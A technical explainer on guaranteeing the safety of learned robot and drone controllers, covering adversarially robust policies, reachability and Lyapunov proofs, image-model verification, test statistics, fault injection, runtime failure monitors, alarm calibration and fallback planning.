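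In a simulated balancing task, the ordinary policy kept a pole upright for the maximum of 200 steps when its observations were correct, but for an average of only 105 when they were attacked. CARRL restored the average to 200. In a simulation with a pedestrian, CARRL reduced collisions but took 1.85 milliseconds per decision instead of 0.30. But when Everett and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ too high, the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. According to MIT AeroAstro's *Algorithm helps artificial intelligence systems dodge “adversarial” inputs*, Everett considers this extreme caution a useful limit when tuning the method.

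The guarantee applies to the network's estimates of value, which may be wrong, especially if the robot is so cautious that it ends up in situations absent from its training. The network also learned those values from correct observations, so they don't account for further errors at later steps. A sequence of false observations can be much worse than a single one, as the simulated Ant robot showed.

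Everett and colleagues suggest setting $\varepsilon$ to two standard deviations of the sensor's error, which covers about 95% of readings if the errors are normally distributed. At 20 independent readings per second, about one reading per second would still fall outside the limit.

### Proofs about the whole loop

*Reachability analysis* follows a set of states through time. It starts with, say, every distance from 20 to 21 metres and every speed from 9 to 10 metres per second. At each step, it bounds the possible sensor readings, then the commands, then the next states. If none of the resulting sets includes a collision, the robot cannot collide within that many steps from any state in the starting set. When the bounds at one step are wider than necessary, the excess carries over to the next, so the software may have to split the starting set into small cells or work backwards from the collision.

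A *Lyapunov function* can give a guarantee with no time limit. It assigns a number $V(x)$ to each state, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step:

$$V(x_{t+1}) < V(x_t) \quad \text{for } x_t \neq 0.$$

For the firm drone controller with perfect sensing, $V(x) = x^2$ works because every step halves the deviation and so quarters $V$. If $V$ decreases throughout a region and a set of the form $V(x) < c$ fits inside it, a robot that starts in that set stays there and approaches the target. The bound for the same drone with imperfect sensing also came from a simple proof about a closed loop.

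In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) trained two networks together, a controller and a Lyapunov function $V$. The controller first learned to copy a conventional one. The program then searched for states where $V$ failed to decrease and trained both networks on them. This continued until a solver confirmed the decrease in every cell of the region, except in a small area around the target where the decrease is too small to check reliably.

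Researchers tested six types of Lyapunov function on a pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path, each with two state variables. The controllers had 177 parameters. Of 60 runs, 59 produced a certificate within 15 minutes on a desktop processor. A neural Lyapunov function certified the largest region on average for the pendulum, but a simple quadratic function did best for the vehicle once the researchers extended the check beyond the training region. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certified a controller for a system with three state variables, in which a magnet holds up an iron ball. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) adapted a neural network verifier to check Lyapunov functions for systems that change continuously rather than in steps.

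The pendulum, vehicle and magnet controllers all receive the exact state, which a real robot never has. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) extends such proofs to controllers that act on measurements. A second network estimates the state, and the proof covers both the true state and the estimation error. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) points out that this adds both dimensions and a network to the problem.

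*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a test problem with a controller of this kind for a simplified quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. Its networks are shallow, and each question concerns only a small part of the state space. The proof still needs an equation that links the measurement to the state, which engineers can write for an angle sensor but not for a camera.

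### When perception is good near the training data

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* avoids the need for a camera equation by making an assumption about the perception error. The vehicle's dynamics must be linear and known. A learned program estimates the position from each image, with an error $e(x)$ that depends on the vehicle's state $x$. The error is at most $R_0$ at the training states, and near each training state $x_d$ it changes gradually:

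$$\|e(x)-e(x_d)\| \le S\,\|x-x_d\| \quad \text{whenever } \|x-x_d\|\le r.$$

Let $E$ be the largest perception error during a drive and $D$ the largest distance from the training states. With perfect perception that distance would be at most $\rho$, and the controller turns perception errors into deviations at most $G$ times as large. Then

$$E \le R_0 + S D \qquad \text{and} \qquad D \le \rho + G E.$$

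Putting the second inequality into the first gives

$$E \le \frac{R_0 + S\rho}{1-SG},$$

provided that $SG < 1$ and $D$ stays within $r$. (The formula printed in the paper omits the $S$ in front of $\rho$, but the two inequalities lead to this version.) For example, suppose $R_0 = 0.05$ m, $S = 0.2$, $\rho = 0.1$ m, $r = 1$ m and $G = 2$. The perception error is then at most 0.12 m and the vehicle stays within 0.33 m of its training states. Any $G$ up to 3.6 would keep it within 1 m.

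This is the same small-gain argument, except that engineers can estimate $S$ from images and then design a controller with a small enough $G$. Tests in the driving simulator CARLA used a system with two positions and two velocities. One perception program was a network that needed about 30,000 training images. The robust controllers kept the system near the training data, while standard controllers let it drift away until perception failed.

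The main theorem assumes that the image depends only on the vehicle's state, so the same state always produces the same image. Rain breaks this assumption because it changes the image even when the vehicle's distance from the training states is zero. The paper suggests an extension to noise whose effect on perception is bounded, but somebody would have to establish that bound for rain.

### Which images can a camera produce?

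A proof needs a description of all admissible inputs. For a camera, these are the images it could really take from each position, and nobody can write down every image of a wet road. This set is still much smaller than the set of all possible images, which has about $10^{308}$ members even at 8 × 16 pixels with 256 shades of grey. If the proof admitted all of them, it would have to allow an image of an empty road when an obstacle is directly ahead, and no controller that relies on the camera could be safe under that assumption.

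*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) approximated this set with an image generator. In the case study, an aircraft taxis down a runway, using a camera on its wing to stay between the edges. The generator receives the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two other numbers that vary the picture. Connecting the generator to the controller produces a single network that existing methods can analyse, with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

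This required large simplifications. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the researchers reduced the images from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in greyscale. They also replaced the generator with a smaller network that imitated it. The generator had itself learned to imitate images from a flight simulator, so the proof applied to simulated images that had been approximated twice.

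Another weakness of the older generators is that their additional numbers have no physical meaning, so a proof for all values from −0.8 to 0.8 does not correspond to any known range of weather. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) addressed this in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. In their model, each number represents a physical quantity such as the lighting, so an engineer can compare a range of lighting with records of real conditions.

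Researchers analysed a simulated car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. Its controller receives the exact speed and an image of 32 × 32 pixels, 20 times per second. They divided the possible starting states, defined by distance and speed, into 10,000 cells. The table shows how many cells each method could decide.

| Image model | Method | GPU-hours | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided |
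|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, greyscale | Earlier method | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Older, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| New, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

In some cells the car presumably starts too close and too fast to stop, so the high number of failures need not mean that the controller is bad. Nearly all the undecided cells in the last row are ones Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed. They estimate that the colour version would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

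More accurate perception made the proof harder. In about ten GPU-hours, the method verified 120 cells with a small convolutional network that misjudged distances by 0.38 m on average, but only ten with a larger attention-based network that misjudged them by 0.17 m. The number of state variables matters even more. A grid with 100 divisions per variable has 10,000 cells for two variables, but $10^{48}$ for the 24 numbers in PX4's state estimate. Better methods can avoid a uniform grid, but the systems verified in published work are still far simpler than a delivery drone.

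The new image model reproduced unseen colour frames more faithfully than the old one, with an average similarity of 0.82 compared with 0.49, where 1 means identical. But those frames came from a simulator, and a model with a high average could still be unable to produce a few real images. The proof about the worst case therefore rests on an average measured in simulation. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to a real camera.

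### What a clean test record shows

A road test uses real images and so avoids the problem of modelling the camera. If a robot fails with probability $p$ in each trial and the trials are independent, it passes all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

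A robot that passes all of its 100 trials may still fail 3% of the time, according to what statisticians call the *rule of three*. To show that it fails less than once in a million trials, engineers would need about three million trials without a failure.

The limit also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. Suppose a drone makes 3,000 clean landings, three of them in fog. Its overall failure rate is probably below 0.1%, but three clean landings are consistent with a failure rate in fog of up to 63% ($0.37^3 \approx 0.05$). Repeating one simulated flight with the same random seed adds no independent trials. Strictly speaking, a software update restarts the count, unless engineers can show that the change doesn't affect the behaviour under test.

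### Searching for failures

Engineers can find failures with far fewer trials if they choose each trial on the basis of earlier results. The bisection of fog levels for SLAM and the learned attack on ANYmal were both searches of this kind. Such searches may find a failure that would almost never occur in service, however. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore looked for the most probable sequence of image disturbances $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T$ that makes a taxiing aircraft fail. If the disturbances are independent, the problem is

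$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(\delta_t) \quad \text{such that the aircraft fails.}$$

Suppose that either one extreme disturbance or a series of ten mild ones causes a failure. If the extreme disturbance has a probability of one in a million and each mild one has a probability of one in three, the series has a probability of about 1 in 59,000, so it is the more urgent problem. A test that examined images separately would miss it. Julian and colleagues' method found failures caused by more probable disturbances than the comparison methods did, although the result depends on having a realistic $p$.

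Searches and proofs work well together. In the braking study, random sampling of starting states and conditions found most of the failing runs with little computation. A more computationally intensive analysis then showed that the remaining cells contained no failures in the modelled world. Search alone could not have shown this, because a better search might still have found a failure.

### Exceptional values

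Some unexpected inputs come from a robot's own software rather than its surroundings. When a calculation has no valid result, such as zero divided by zero, software often stores the value NaN ("not a number"). *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes tests that inserted such values into 17 robot systems over five years. The testing tool intercepted messages between a robot's programs and changed selected fields, for instance to NaN, infinity or a very large number. It left the other messages intact so that the robot kept operating. It also checked whether the robot followed safety rules, such as not moving while its emergency stop was engaged.

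One robot kept accelerating after its measured speed became NaN. Its software checked whether the speed was greater than a limit, but any ordinary comparison with NaN is false, so the software never detected that the robot was too fast. The gate in a Kalman filter could fail in the same way if it rejects a reading only when the difference from the prediction exceeds a limit. NaN would pass, and every estimate calculated from it would also be NaN. Interval bounds would not reveal this fault, because NaN lies outside every interval of real numbers.

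Hutchison and colleagues analysed more than 150 faults from 11 of the projects. One bad value in one field was enough to trigger 42% of them. About 69% showed up as crashes or hangs, but in one system with written safety rules, 64% of the faults broke a rule without causing either. Simple checks on incoming data could have prevented most of the faults, and only 14 could not have been caught this way. The systems were mostly prototypes and the study is from 2018, so the percentages may not hold for current products. The method remains useful for learned systems because ordinary software carries the data to and from their networks.

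### Unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a component fault, either from the limits of sensors and algorithms or from foreseeable misuse. Other standards cover component faults and deliberate attacks. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

Engineers can test the vehicle directly in a known hazardous scenario, then improve the design or restrict where it drives. They cannot write a test for an unknown scenario, so they have to look for such scenarios, for example with long road trials and randomised simulations, and keep monitoring the vehicles after release. Thick smoke at a fire scene without cones may have been an unknown hazard to Zoox before June 2026, and now the company can test for it. The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is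 acceptably low, not proof that no unknown hazards remain.

Engineers can estimate how often new hazards will appear with a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a fleet drives for 10,000 hours and encounters 20 kinds of hazardous situation, five of them in only one hour each. The expected number of new kinds in the next hour is then about 5/10,000, or one every 2,000 hours. The estimate doesn't cover how dangerous the new kinds will be, and it holds only while the fleet operates under similar conditions. Moving the fleet from a desert city to one with frequent floods would make it unreliable.

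## Can a robot notice trouble and fall back in time?

Some hazards will first appear in service, however well engineers test a robot. A *runtime monitor* checks the robot while it operates and raises an alarm when the robot's outputs should not be trusted. The robot then switches to a *fallback*, a simpler and safer behaviour such as landing in a field, so the alarm is useful only if it comes while a safe action is still possible.

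### What can a monitor watch?

One option is to measure how unusual the current input is. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, use a network to turn each observation into a list of numbers $e$. They store the lists $e_1,\dots,e_N$ from earlier operation that went well, and calculate the score

$$s = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e}{\|e_i\|\,\|e\|},$$

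which is low if at least one stored observation resembles the current one. Other monitors use an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It does this well for images like those in its training data, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image.

A monitor can also compare the outputs of an *ensemble*, several networks that learned the same task from different random starting weights. If five networks put the ground 10 m below a drone, give or take 20 cm, the estimate is more likely to be sound than if their outputs range from 4 to 15 m. But networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and running five large models takes five times the computation. A monitor can instead draw several actions from one model and measure how much they differ, which takes less computation.

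Sensors can check each other too, as when a Kalman filter's gate rejects a height reading that is too far from the prediction.

For policies that output actions in chunks, successive plans offer another check. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a monitor called STAC. Each new chunk overlaps with the previous one, so the policy plans some moments twice. STAC compares the two plans for those moments and adds up the differences over the run:

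$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=1}^{j} D\big(\bar P_i, \tilde P_i\big).$$

Here $\bar P_i$ and $\tilde P_i$ are the earlier and later distributions of the actions for the same moments, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. STAC compares distributions because two single samples could differ even though nothing is wrong, for example when a policy has two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

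If a robot's plans stay consistent while it puts a cup in the wrong place, STAC will miss the error. Agia therefore also checks progress on the task. A vision-language model receives a description of the task, the video so far, the time elapsed and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is failing.

### Unusual inputs and dangerous ones

A new object is often harmless. In one of the 2024 experiments, a real drone was about to land on a red box when its monitor flagged a keyboard on the floor nearby. The keyboard had not been there during earlier flights, but it did not affect the landing.

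Conversely, a drone may recognise a landing pad with high confidence although the building under it is on fire. Sinha and colleagues also tested simulated cars with a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights, where both objects are familiar and only their combination is misleading.

Agia measured both problems in a simulation in which two mobile robots close a box. With boxes like those in training, the policy succeeded in 91% of runs. A monitor that compared the policy's image features with stored ones detected only a quarter of the failures. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but the monitor raised an alarm in every one of those successful runs.

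### Setting the alarm threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. *Conformal calibration* sets this threshold from recorded runs, without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution.

Suppose engineers record 19 successful runs, note the highest score in each, and use the largest of the 19 as the threshold. If the next successful run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The chance that it ranks first and causes a false alarm is therefore 1 in 20, or 5%. In general, if the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ such scores, the chance of a false alarm during a successful run is at most

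$$1 - \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

Agia calibrated one test on a real robot with ten runs, which is too few to guarantee a rate of 5%. The lowest rate that ten runs can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Many monitors vary the threshold over the run because scores can change even when nothing is wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) gives this as the reason a fixed threshold fails.

Calibration on successful runs limits false alarms but not missed failures. To limit those, engineers need recordings of failures. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, collect trial runs in which the perception error sometimes exceeds a set limit. They use only the first such moment in each run, because later moments in the same run are not independent of it. With $n$ recorded faults, the chance of missing a new one is at most

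$$\delta + \frac{1}{n+1} + \mathrm{TV}(P,P').$$

The engineers choose $\delta$. The last term is the *total variation distance* between the conditions during calibration, $P$, and those in use, $P'$. It is the most that the probability of any event can differ between the two. With $\delta = 5\%$, 49 recorded faults and unchanged conditions, the limit is 7%. If the distance is 0.3, the limit rises to 37%.

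Nobody knows this distance in advance, so the guarantee is weakest when conditions are new. Changing the controller can also invalidate the guarantee, because a different controller takes the robot to different places. The monitor may still work well, but the calibration no longer guarantees that. In the box experiment, one version of STAC raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs with familiar boxes and 7% with unfamiliar ones. For the monitor based on image features, the false alarm rate rose from 2% to 100%.

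### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose that one check in 10,000 involves real danger, and that a monitor detects 95% of dangerous cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe ones. In 10,000 checks, it will produce 0.95 real alarms and about 100 false ones on average. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 1}{0.95 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. Detecting the 5% of dangerous cases that are now missed would hardly change the share of alarms that are real.

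Experiments can hide this problem because they usually include many failures. For instance, *SAFE* (2025) collected equal numbers of successful and failed runs on a real robot. It also matters whether a false-alarm rate applies to each check or to a whole run. If a drone checks its images 20 times per second and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it will have one every five seconds on average.

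### How well do monitors for robot policies work?

Agia tested STAC and the video check on a real robot that pushes a chair under a table, with ten successful and ten failed runs.

| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the policy's actions | 60% | 10% | 10.7 s |
| STAC | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| Video check (GPT-4o) | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
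| STAC and video check together | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

The two checks complement each other. In simulations where the robot's actions stayed consistent during most failures, STAC alone detected 44% of the failures. Adding a video check raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The second check needed video because GPT-4o classed every successful run of the box task as a failure when it received only a single image.

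The percentages are rough because there were so few runs on the real robot. Ten of the combined monitor's eleven alarms were for real failures, but if the robot failed in only 1% of runs, the same detection and false-alarm rates would mean that only about one alarm in eleven was real. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, so the detection times in the table probably do not include that wait. Agia describes the method as detecting failures as they happen, not predicting them.

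*SAFE* uses the policy's internal features instead. When a vision-language-action model is failing, these features tend to move into the same region whatever the task. A small network learns to recognise that region from successful and failed runs, and adds less than a millisecond per decision. The next table compares *SAFE* with other signals in simulation. The score is the probability, in per cent, that a failed run gets a higher value than a successful one, so guessing scores 50.

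| Signal | Tasks used to train the monitor | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about each output token | 55.8 | 61.6 |
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| Disagreement between successive plans | 74.2 | 73.7 |
| Distance from stored features | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| *SAFE* | 81.4 | 78.0 |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because token uncertainty applied to only two of the four test settings and the comparison of plans applied to three. Sampling ten actions made π0 take about 1.5 times as long.

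A monitor that works for one policy may be useless for another. With ten samples per step, STAC scored 85 on new tasks for one version of π0 but 48, no better than guessing, for another. STAC normally draws many more samples, up to 256, which may partly explain the poor result.

To measure lead time, people marked the moment in each failed run when something had gone wrong or somebody should have stepped in. *SAFE* could reach high accuracy early in a run, and some of its alarms may have come before the marked moment. *ReAP* (2026) aims to give earlier warning by estimating the risk of a proposed action before the robot carries it out.

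A monitor that detects a failing run may not be able to identify the type of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a monitor could do both on a real robot. One version identified the type correctly 57.2% of the time on familiar tasks but 15.8% of the time on new ones, below the 20% expected from guessing. A robot that chose its fallback by type of failure would therefore often choose the wrong one.

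### A second opinion from a language model

A slower check can filter out alarms about harmless inputs. In the 2024 system, AESOP, a fast novelty check triggers a language model, which uses a description of the scene to determine whether the robot should carry on. In written scenarios about an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning selected a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones.

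If the second check performed equally well on the alarms in the earlier example, about one in 13 of the remaining alarms would be real, up from one in 106. But the two checks together would miss 15% of dangerous cases, compared with 5% for the first check alone.

The fast check took about 0.05 seconds on a computer that a drone can carry. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds over the network and GPT-4 took 18.9. A car moving at 15 metres per second covers about 46 metres in 3.1 seconds, before it starts to brake. These models are old, and newer ones may be faster or more accurate.

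### A way out at every step

A robot that begins to plan its escape after the alarm may find that no escape is left. The 2023 method prevents this with *model predictive control* (MPC), in which a controller repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first command and plans again. At every step, it computes two plans:

1. The normal plan continues the task.
2. The fallback plan leads to a *recovery set*, a set of states in which the robot can stay safe without the suspect sensor. It has to work for every perception error and every gust of wind within set limits.
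3. Both plans must begin with the same command, which the robot carries out.
4. If the monitor then raises an alarm, the robot follows the rest of the fallback plan it already has. Otherwise it computes two new plans.

Because the first command is shared, continuing the task for one more step never uses up the way out.

Sinha and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated drone that has to cross a busy road. Its fallback is to land off the road. The drone approached while it could still land on the near side, slowed down, and crossed only once it had found a plan that would reach the far side. A second drone looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed, and it came down on the road.

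They also simulated an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. Its perception network had learned from 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, and the researchers then tested the aircraft in rain, snow and darkness. An autoencoder served as the monitor, and the fallback was to brake. After 100 calibration runs, they made 900 test runs. With the permitted risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where it braked, it would otherwise have failed.

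The perception network hadn't been trained on rain, but the monitor had been calibrated on the same mixture of weather as the test. The experiment shows that a hundred trial runs can make an already trained network much safer in a new place. It doesn't test weather that was missing from both the network's training and the trial runs.

### Waiting for the answer

The 2023 method acts as soon as an alarm is raised, which leaves no time for a language model to choose between several fallbacks. AESOP keeps every fallback available by requiring the plans to share the same commands from the alarm until the latest time the model's answer could arrive. In practice, the drone slows down, then resumes its task if the model classifies the object as harmless.

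In 500 simulated scenarios with a delay of up to 1.5 seconds, AESOP always reached the landing area the language model had chosen. The 2023 method did so in 23% of cases, and a planner that started only after the danger was known did so in 15%.

These figures measure whether the drone reached the chosen area, not whether the choice was right. The guarantee also fails if the answer takes longer than planned, and GPT-3.5's average delay in the hardware tests was twice the 1.5 seconds. Allowing more time makes the drone more cautious and may leave it with no option that stays open long enough.

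Delay matters for other remedies too. The recovery adapter for robot arms helped much less when it took over later. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore argues for testing monitors together with the interventions they trigger, because a monitor may predict failures well and still not prevent any.

### When is stopping unsafe?

A fallback needs enough time, working sensors and a safe place to go. Stopping seems to need the least of all three, but it is safe only in some places. In another of the 2023 simulations, a drone lost its vision just before landing. Its fallback was to climb into open space, because descending blindly could have ended in a crash. Where the drone had to stay within a limited area, it had to land instead, because the wind could push it out undetected if it kept flying.

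The taxiing aircraft counted as safe once it stopped, but on a real runway another aircraft may be approaching. When robotaxis stalled during the San Francisco power cut, they blocked streets together. Whether a stopping place is safe therefore depends on other traffic and on how many robots stop at once.

The 2023 method does not let the robot return to normal operation after an alarm, so one false alarm ends the task.

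### Does the monitor face the same surprise?

A learned monitor can fail for the same reason as the policy it watches. If the policy's image features barely change when smoke appears, a monitor that reads those features has little to detect.

The evidence supports this worry. In one of the *SAFE* comparisons, a monitor based on the distance from stored features scored 88 on tasks from its training and 53 on new ones. In the tests with simulated cars, an image-based novelty check raised false alarms on 5% of safe images, but the rate rose to 57% when the stored images no longer included the test routes. Sinha and colleagues cite a proof that, in several settings, no learning method can guarantee reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs.

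Monitors have an easier task than policies because they only have to detect that an estimate is untrustworthy, not produce the right one. They can also use different information, such as readings from a barometer, which does not depend on light, or a rule that no drone climbs 50 m in a second, which needs no training data.

A second check catches far more errors if it doesn't tend to fail in the same conditions as the first. Suppose a camera system misses 1% of obstacles and a second sensor misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, 0.1% of obstacles get past both. But if half of the camera's misses occur in heavy rain, and the second sensor always fails in such rain, about 0.55% get past both, so the second sensor catches about 45% of the camera's misses instead of 90%.

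The fallback depends on its sensors in the same way. The 2023 guarantee assumes that the measurements the fallback uses, such as the drone's orientation and speed, are always correct. Vibration in an inertial sensor would violate that assumption, so a drone whose camera and inertial sensor fail together has no guarantee.

Simple checks therefore work well for rain on a lens or a frozen sensor, but not when the measurements are correct and the situation itself is abnormal. A barometer, for example, cannot detect that the roof below is burning. To recognize that, the robot needs a learned detector, which will also raise false alarms. AESOP sensibly limits their effect by having the first alarm only slow the drone down, so a harmless keyboard delays the delivery by a few seconds instead of preventing it.
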